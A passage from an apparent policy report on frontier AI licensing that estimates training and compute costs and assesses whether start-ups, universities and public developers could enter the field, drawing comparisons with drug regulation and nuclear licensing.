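10 + 0.6 × 40 + 0.6 × 0.35 × 250 = $86.5 million

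About 12.6 percent of drugs pass all three phases, which makes the cost of each success about $690 million. If investors had to commit the full $300 million at the start, each success would cost about $2.4 billion. The FDA also makes the last and most expensive phase less risky. A company can ask the agency to agree in writing that a planned trial would be good enough to support approval, and the agency can withdraw its agreement only if an important new scientific issue comes up. A small company can also avoid the fee of over $4 million on its first application.

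A small company can more safely show its molecule to investors and possible buyers if it holds a patent, which lasts 20 years from filing and keeps them from simply copying the molecule. Approval also depends mostly on evidence about the drug, and that evidence keeps its value if the company is sold.

### Entry that ends in a sale

Many small drug companies never compete with the large ones. They sell themselves, or the rights to their drug, before the last trials or soon after approval, because a large company already has the factories, sales staff and experience with regulators around the world. Pharmasset had fewer than 100 employees when it developed a treatment that cures most cases of hepatitis C. Gilead agreed to buy it for about $11 billion in 2011. The FDA approved the drug two years later, and patients got it from Gilead instead of from a new competitor.

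Drug companies occasionally buy a competing project mainly to eliminate the competition. Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma followed thousands of drug projects and found that companies were less likely to continue developing a drug they had acquired if it would compete with one of their own. In 2021 they estimated that 5 to 7 percent of the acquisitions they studied were made to shut down a future rival. They couldn't observe the buyers' motives directly, so they compared overlapping projects with similar ones that posed no threat to the buyer.

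Some newcomers do stay independent and become large, but it takes a long time. Regeneron, founded in 1988, got its first approval in 2008.

For AI, this complicates the case for stopping licensees from buying newcomers. Suppose investors think a start-up has a 5 percent chance of becoming an independent developer worth $40 billion and a 25 percent chance of being sold to an incumbent for $4 billion. The first possibility has an expected value of $2 billion and the second $1 billion, so a ban on selling to incumbents would remove a third of the start-up's value. If the start-up could instead sell to a company without a license for $2 billion, the ban would remove only a sixth. The ban probably still makes sense under a cap, where each independent licensee matters more. Without a cap, it seems better to block only the purchases that would remove a serious competitor.

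AI development is most like drug development in its early spending, since an AI developer can also test a method on small models before paying for a large one. The comparison is weakest in what the company sells. A successful drug can earn money for a decade under patent, while a frontier model may be out of date within a year. AI developers mostly keep their best training methods secret instead of patenting them, so a start-up that explains its method to a possible buyer may lose the secret. Stealing a drug recipe would mainly hurt the company's profits, but a stolen frontier model could endanger the public, so an AI licensing office would have to inspect the company as well as the product.

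### When newcomers kept coming

Newcomers did best when they could start with a small product that customers wanted, such as a prepaid card, ratings of one kind of bond, or a single drug. A small general-purpose AI model is harder to sell if a better one costs little more. A specialized model, such as one unusually good at designing proteins, might be a better place to start.

Investors kept funding companies where the regulator made its decisions before the largest expenses. Drug companies get the results of small trials before they pay for large ones, and a British bank can get its restricted license before it finishes raising capital. A regulator licensing frontier AI training could likewise decide first on the plans, then on the security of the data center, and then on the full training run, and each decision would need a deadline.

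Investors also need a way to make money once a company has its license. In the United States after 2010, a new bank could get a charter but had little prospect of profit, only partly because of the requirements for opening one. In a weak market, large public computing programs or early government contracts could help AI newcomers more than easier entry criteria would.

Finally, customers have to be willing and allowed to use any licensed firm. A government can't make them trust a newcomer, but it can accept every licensed developer whose model passes the relevant tests under its own purchasing rules. It could ask banks, insurers and other regulated companies to do the same, and it could publish the test results so that an unknown company with a good model wouldn't have to spend ten years building a reputation.

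## Whether new firms, universities and public developers could enter

Training a frontier model costs so much that most would-be entrants could never do it, so a licensing law would change little for them. But a license requirement might keep out a newcomer that could raise the money.

### What a frontier developer spends

The easiest cost to estimate is that of the final training run, which produces the model a developer releases. The largest known run produced Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Other leading developers don't publish their figures, and some have probably trained larger models since.

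Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert computation into money with this formula:

cost = FLOP / (peak speed × utilization × 3,600) × rent per chip-hour

Peak speed is the number of operations a chip can perform in a second, and utilization is the share of that speed it reaches in practice. An H100 has a peak speed of about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. At 30 percent utilization, a training run the size of Grok 4's takes about 470 million chip-hours, or 14 weeks on 200,000 chips. At the March 2026 rent of $2.35 per chip-hour, that run alone would cost $1.1 billion, more than the $1 billion spending trigger that Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest.

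In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg puts the cost of the most expensive training run so far lower, at hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4's. That figure covers electricity and wear on the hardware, but a newcomer would probably have to rent chips at the market price.

The final training run is a small part of what a developer spends on research computing. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only about 10 percent of it went to the final runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Final runs took 23 percent at MiniMax and 12 percent at Z.ai, two Chinese developers with research computing budgets of $141 million and $216 million. A developer doing a run the size of Grok 4's would spend about $5 billion on research computing in total if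 the run took the same share as at MiniMax, and about $11 billion if it took the same share as at OpenAI.

A follower might manage with the lower figure because it can see which methods worked for the leaders and train on their models' answers. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting over 13 million exchanges from its model Claude. Denain and Wu consider MiniMax's higher share consistent with followers catching up cheaply, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

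A developer can also spend heavily on a training run and gain little. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that Grok 4 learned from more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked its competitors' algorithmic improvements. A newcomer therefore needs people who know which experiments to run, and it has to hire most of them from incumbents.

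After training, a developer also needs chips to serve its customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing the five largest developers had for all purposes at the end of 2025, measured in H100 equivalents:

| Developer | Computing capacity | Range (90 percent confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
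| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI's computers drew 1.9 gigawatts of power by then, up from 0.2 gigawatts two years earlier. A typical one-gigawatt AI data center costs $38 billion to build, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware, so a newcomer doesn't have to build a data center, but it does have to convince a data center's owners that it will pay rent for years. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) counts $630 billion of computing contracts in Anthropic's filing to sell shares, and the company can't cancel 70 percent of them. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion.

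Anthropic can sign such contracts because it has customers. It took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and $16.8 billion in the third quarter. Its main cost in the first half was compute and infrastructure, at $8.945 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). OpenAI, by contrast, spent $34 billion in 2025 and took in $13 billion, according to the accounts described in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. A newcomer has to persuade investors to cover several years of losses without having a billion users to show them.

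There are still plenty of chips outside the leading companies. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five largest developers together used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. But this could change quickly. If OpenAI and Anthropic started with a fifth of the total between them and kept growing a third faster than the rest of the industry, they would have about 80 percent within five years. A newcomer that spent two of those years waiting for a license would then face a tighter market for chips.

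### How recent entrants got started

xAI took the expensive route. Musk founded it in March 2023, and it raised $12 billion in 2024. It rented computing from Oracle at first, then installed 100,000 H100s in a former factory in Memphis in 122 days. In February 2025 it released Grok 3, the first model that Epoch AI estimates took more than 10²⁶ FLOP. That brought xAI close to the frontier in just under two years.

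xAI is now part of SpaceX. In 2026 it agreed to rent all of its first Memphis data center, Colossus 1, and part of the second to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year. It still trains its own models, and *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) lists its Grok 4.5 among the releases of July 2026. But a regulator counting independent competitors would have to consider that xAI now earns a great deal of money from Anthropic.

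DeepSeek got close to the frontier with far fewer resources. Liang Wenfeng, who ran a Chinese hedge fund called High-Flyer, founded it in 2023 with the fund's money. High-Flyer had bought about 10,000 Nvidia chips before American export controls made that difficult, so DeepSeek didn't need to rent computing power from an incumbent. It trained its V3 model on 2,048 chips and put the cost of the final run at $5.6 million, excluding earlier research. In January 2025, about 18 months after it started, it released R1, which nearly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and coding.

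DeepSeek used only about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train V3, so it would not have needed a license under ControlAI's 10²⁵ threshold. A firm with good methods and a patient backer can make surprising progress without reaching the threshold. Chinese developers have not fully caught up, though. In Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model at cybersecurity tasks, was six to seven months behind the best closed models. The shortage of chips is one likely reason. Huawei's large data center in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

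Safe Superintelligence (SSI) raised its money on the reputation of one researcher, Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist. He founded it with two colleagues in June 2024, and it raised $1 billion within three months. 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026) reports that SSI had raised $7 billion by July 2026 and had no revenue. Its LinkedIn page listed 33 people. The $7 billion would have covered the research computing for a training run the size of Grok 4's, if SSI needed as much research computing relative to the run as MiniMax did.

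Outsiders can't tell how close SSI is to the frontier. It had not unveiled a product by late August, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). Sutskever thinks enlarging today's models brings diminishing returns, and he wants to find a different method before selling anything. SSI had relied mainly on chips from Google, a direct competitor. In July 2026 Nvidia bought a substantial stake, reportedly for $5 billion. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reports that SSI expects to have ten times as much computing power within a year.

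Nvidia obtained rare access to SSI's secret research before investing in the company, according to 余 (2026) in *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元*. A license that required developers to protect their training methods would complicate such deals. The regulator would have to vet the chip supplier too, or cut newcomers off from one of their few sources of money and hardware.

Nvidia made a similar deal with Thinking Machines Lab, which Mira Murati, a former chief technology officer of OpenAI, launched in February 2025. The lab raised $2 billion within five months. Its first product, released in October 2025, was a service for adapting other developers' open models, which brought in customers without requiring the lab to train a frontier model. By January 2026 several founders had left, some for OpenAI. A start-up licensed for its staff's expertise can lose those people quickly, because incumbents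 can offer them more money and more chips.

### Which of them would have passed

Suppose a strict law had required applicants to show experienced staff, enough money for a frontier run, a written safety plan and a data center secure against organized criminals. None of these four companies had such a data center on the day it was founded, so none could have passed then.

| Developer | Experienced staff | Money | Likely result |
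|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, 2023 | Yes | Musk could have guaranteed it | Refused at first, then admitted |
| DeepSeek, 2023 | Little work on large models | Enough for small runs | Refused, but could train below 10²⁵ |
| SSI, 2024 | Yes | $1 billion after three months | Refused until it raised more |
| Thinking Machines, 2025 | Yes, but some soon left | $2 billion after five months | Refused until it raised more |

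These are guesses, because the companies have disclosed little about their early security. They suggest that a preliminary license, conditional on later funding and inspection, would have made a large difference, because three of the four companies had the staff at the start.

xAI would have had the most to lose from a slow regulator. The FCC took an average of 233 days to award a license by auction, almost twice as long as xAI took to install its first 100,000 chips. On the other hand, xAI published its first draft of a safety framework only in February 2025, the month it released Grok 3. A licensing office would have made it write the plan before training the model, which is much of the reason for having a license.

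So the main obstacle for a new firm depends on who founds it. A few well-known people can raise billions of dollars without a product, but a license that took years to get could stop them. For everyone else, the main obstacle is the cost of computing. A small firm such as Magic, which reports matching large models on a budget of millions of dollars, might not face either obstacle until it tried to scale up.

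### What universities can train

Apoorv Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions in 2024, and two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their computing resources at three out of five or lower. But some universities have substantial machines. Princeton bought 300 H100 GPUs, the University of Bristol runs Britain's Isambard-AI, and the University of Texas is the site of Horizon, a new national machine.

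The table shows how long each computer would need for one training run the size of Grok 4's if nobody else used it. The estimates assume 30 percent utilization for every computer and count each of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips as 2.3 H100s.

| Computer | Chips | Time for one run |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's fleet, end of 2025 | 1.74 million H100 equivalents | 11 days |
| Solstice, planned US laboratory machine | 100,000 Blackwells | 3 months |
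| JUPITER, Germany | About 24,000 | 2 years |
| Alps, Switzerland | About 10,800 | 5 years |
| Horizon, Texas | 4,000 Blackwells | 6 years |
| Isambard-AI, Bristol | 5,448 | 10 years |
| Princeton's cluster | 300 | 178 years |

These times are underestimates, because hundreds of scientists share the larger machines and the developer would also need computing time for experiments. A university could not train a frontier model on any of the academic computers in the table before the model became obsolete.

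The main American program for giving researchers computing time and data is the National AI Research Resource. In 2023 a federal task force recommended spending $2.6 billion on it over six years. That is $433 million a year, the same amount Anthropic spent on computing in 2023 and about 1 percent of what it now spends a year. The National Science Foundation (NSF) has run a much smaller pilot since January 2024, with companies donating some of the computing time and credits.

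In August 2025 the NSF and Nvidia committed $152 million over five years to fully open models for science from the Allen Institute for AI, a Seattle nonprofit that works with several universities. The institute publishes its training data and methods as well as its weights, so other researchers can repeat or change any step. This work is useful but not at the frontier, and the grant would pay for only about 3 percent of the research computing behind a run of Grok 4's size.

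Some academic groups get closer to the frontier by leaving the university to form a company. Z.ai grew out of a laboratory at Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2019 and sold shares to the public in January 2026. As a company, it could raise more money and pay higher salaries than the university could. A government that wants more frontier developers with academic roots could let professors take leave to start companies, and could limit the share of those companies that universities can demand.

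The cost of computing already keeps universities from training frontier models, but a license could still hurt them if the trigger were low. At the same rent and utilization, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $22 million, which a well-funded laboratory with $50 million a year could just about afford. In the earlier example, the required security would cost $200 million a year, nine times as much as the run. A low trigger with fixed security rules would therefore keep universities from training models they could otherwise afford, even models far behind the frontier.

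### A research license, or access to licensees' models

A research license could reduce that problem by letting a university train above the trigger if it agreed not to sell or publish the model without further approval. The law could drop requirements that make sense only for a business, such as insurance against harm to customers, and match the security requirements to what the model can do. A model no more capable than one already available for download needs little protection from theft. But a university using a new method that might give much better results would have to meet the same security standard as a company.

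The law would need to stop a company from funding a university to train a model under the easier rules and then hiring the whole team. The university's license might cap the computation per training run, require the university to keep control of the weights, and require any buyer of the model to obtain a full license.

Most academic research questions don't require training a frontier model. A researcher who wants to know whether a model deceives its users can often find out by querying it. Studying the calculations inside a model requires access to its weights, which academics can get by downloading open models, though these are perhaps half a year behind the frontier. That delay matters most for research on dangers that appear first in the strongest models.

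A licensing law could require each licensee, as a condition of its license, to set aside some computing for outside researchers and let a few of them examine its models' weights inside its own secure buildings. If five licensees together spent $100 billion a year on computing, half a percent of that would give researchers $500 million worth, slightly more than the proposed annual budget of the National AI Research Resource. The researchers would also get to use models that no university could train.

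Companies should not choose which researchers get this access, because they might reject their critics. An agency such as the NSF could choose the projects, and the license could forbid a company to block publication except to protect a specific security secret. Even so, researchers couldn't test what would have happened if the developer had trained the model differently, which is a good reason to keep funding smaller open models too.

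Access of this kind seems a much more realistic aim for universities than frontier training. It costs licensees little and benefits many groups, whereas a frontier run would use up the budgets of hundreds of projects. However, it would not increase competition, because a university that studies Claude doesn't give Anthropic's customers another supplier.

### Public developers

Public developers were once fairly close to the frontier in scale. In 2022 more than a thousand volunteer researchers trained the BLOOM model on a French public supercomputer. A common rule estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the small pieces of text a model learns from. By this rule, training BLOOM took about 4 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a sixth as much as Google's PaLM, one of the largest models of that year.

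Switzerland's Apertus is one of the best recent public efforts. Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, trained it with the national supercomputing center and released it in September 2025. The project had more than 10 million chip-hours on the Alps supercomputer and 20 million francs for four years of wider work. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At six FLOP per parameter per token, that took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly one-eightieth as much as Grok 4. The gap in training compute between public projects and leading private models had grown more than tenfold in three years.

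Apertus was designed to be published in full, to respect websites' opt-outs from data collection, and to cover over a thousand languages. It performed about as well as other fully open models of its size but well below the leading commercial ones. At commercial rental rates, the final training run would have cost about $14 million, which is cheap for a national project.

A successor only 1.6 times as large would cross ControlAI's 10²⁵ line, so a law with that trigger would require a license for a public model nowhere near the frontier. The project's policy of publishing its weights would be the hardest thing to reconcile with the license. For this project, the license could become an obstacle before the cost of computing did.

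The European Union has a larger budget. In February 2025 the European Commission announced €20 billion for four AI "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips, and has since enlarged the plan. If the chips are similar to Blackwells, the original four would provide about 0.9 million H100 equivalents, just over half of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. But OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in both 2024 and 2025, and many companies and researchers will share the European sites. The EU would rent computing power to frontier developers rather than develop frontier models itself.

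Europe has had much less money for training models than for building computing facilities. OpenEuroLLM, a project by 20 universities, companies and computing centers to build open models for European languages, began in 2025 with €37.4 million. Renting the chips for one training run the size of Grok 4's would cost more than 25 times as much.

The US Energy Department's laboratories know how to run very large computers. In October 2025 the department announced Solstice, a machine with 100,000 Blackwell chips at Argonne National Laboratory, with Nvidia and Oracle as partners. A month later President Trump ordered the department to start the Genesis Mission, which would combine the laboratories' computers and data to train models for scientific research. Solstice would have more than a third of the computing capacity that SpaceXAI had at the end of 2025, enough to attempt a serious training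 run if the laboratories gave most of it to one model.

They have not tried to do that, as far as is publicly known. The Genesis Mission is meant to speed up work on subjects such as fusion and new materials, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have signed up as collaborators. A laboratory that can use those companies' models for science has little reason to spend a billion dollars building similar ones.

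Supporters of a "public option" think the government should offer its own general-purpose model alongside private ones, much as public universities exist alongside private ones. The government could run it at cost, publish how it worked and keep it available if a licensee raised prices or closed. California took a small step in this direction with SB 53, which set up a consortium to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute. To produce a model, a government would also need to hire people who could build one, and it would have to compete with private salaries to get them.

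An international laboratory could spread the cost. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, estimated in 2025 that a European-led "CERN for AI" would need €30 billion to €35 billion over its first three years, far more than the roughly $5 billion of research computing in the follower's case above. This would also be a new scale of spending for international science, since CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has an annual budget of less than $2 billion.

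The United States, China or the EU as a whole could evidently afford a frontier developer. The harder part would be deciding politically to spend the money on one project, and then buying chips and hiring staff as quickly as a company would. A license would add little difficulty, since the same government could pay for the necessary security. A smaller country such as Switzerland is limited by cost at the frontier, and a license would limit it only if the threshold for requiring one were set too low.

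### When the government licenses itself

A public developer might have to apply to the government that owns it. This could be a problem in the United States, where Smith considers the Energy Department as a possible licensing authority and the Blumenthal–Hawley bill would have the department evaluate advanced models. The department's own laboratories could be applicants, and it would also be judging companies that collaborate with those laboratories.

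Officials might approve the public project too easily, because a refusal would embarrass their own department. They might also be slow to license a private competitor. Inspections would show them private developers' training methods in detail, and those methods could reach the public laboratory even if nobody meant to pass them on. Companies would then have a reason to tell inspectors as little as possible.

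The US Atomic Energy Commission had this conflict from 1954, because it both promoted civilian nuclear power and regulated its safety. Critics argued that it put promotion ahead of safety, and in 1974 Congress split the commission. An independent Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing, and a separate agency that later became part of the Energy Department took over research and promotion.

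Separating nuclear regulation from the government's own reactor operations allowed the government to be an ordinary applicant. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal electricity company, needs licenses from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for its reactors, and the commission has fined it several times. But the separation is incomplete, because the Energy Department mostly oversees the safety of its own reactors. An AI law could leave a similar gap if it exempted national laboratories or the armed forces.

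An AI law should explicitly cover public developers. The licensing agency should have its own budget and leaders whom the president can't dismiss for refusing to license a public project. Outside inspectors could test the public model against the same published standards as everyone else's. Inspectors who had seen a private developer's methods could be barred from the public laboratory for a year or two. Classified military projects would need inspectors with security clearances and, because the public couldn't check the result, a report to a congressional committee.

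The conflict would be greater at an international laboratory with a monopoly. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Newcomers could not enter, and there would be no comparable developer whose work could reveal the consortium's mistakes. Member countries could appoint outside inspectors, but every member would have a stake in the laboratory's success.

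### How much of the gap the proposed help would close

Most of the measures that would help newcomers look small compared with the cost of computing. A follower that devoted the same share of its research computing to final runs as MiniMax did would need about 2.1 billion chip-hours for a model of Grok 4's size, which would cost $4.9 billion at March 2026 rental rates. The table compares this with what each measure would provide in a year.

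| Measure | What it provides in a year | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Set-aside license | No computing | 0% |
| All of Isambard-AI for one project | 48 million chip-hours | 2% |
| Place in a shared secure facility | Saves $140 million on security | 3% |
| Full National AI Research Resource budget for one project | $433 million | 9% |
| A tenth of a European gigafactory | 200 million chip-hours | 10% |
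| Right to rent a tenth of Colossus 1 | 260 million chip-hours, at full price | 13% |
| A whole gigafactory | 2 billion chip-hours | 96% |

Only an entire gigafactory would come close to putting a university or small public developer at the frontier, and no government has offered them one. To close even 9 percent of the gap, the American research program would have to drop all its other users, which would defeat its purpose.

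A set-aside could be very valuable under a cap, even though it closes none of the computing gap. If licenses sold at auction for $5 billion each, a free one would save a newcomer about as much as all this computing costs. A place in a shared secure facility saves little compared with the cost of a frontier run, but a lot compared with a university's budget.

The right to rent chips would help well-funded start-ups most. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider until January 2025, and that month Federal Trade Commission staff warned that partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers could affect other firms' access to computing. Anthropic took all of Colossus 1 in its deal with SpaceX. A rule that reserved a tenth of each very large data center for developers outside the top five would have left about 30,000 H100 equivalents there for newcomers. Renting them would still have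 cost about $600 million a year.

SSI or Thinking Machines could pay that, but a university could not. The rule would also make data centers slightly harder to finance, because banks prefer one large tenant with a long contract. A narrower rule would ban only contracts that bar a cloud company from serving a licensee's competitors. Developers could still rent entire buildings. This rule would be easier to defend, but it would not have kept any of Colossus 1 open.

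These percentages are for a run from mid-2025. If the leaders' largest runs have grown fivefold since then, even a whole gigafactory would cover less than a fifth of one. But a developer that only wanted to match Grok 4 would need less computing each year. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, the $4.9 billion would have fallen to about $490 million by mid-2026, slightly more than the American program's proposed annual budget. Public money on the scale already under discussion could therefore support a developer a year or two behind the frontier, if a government was willing to concentrate it on one project.
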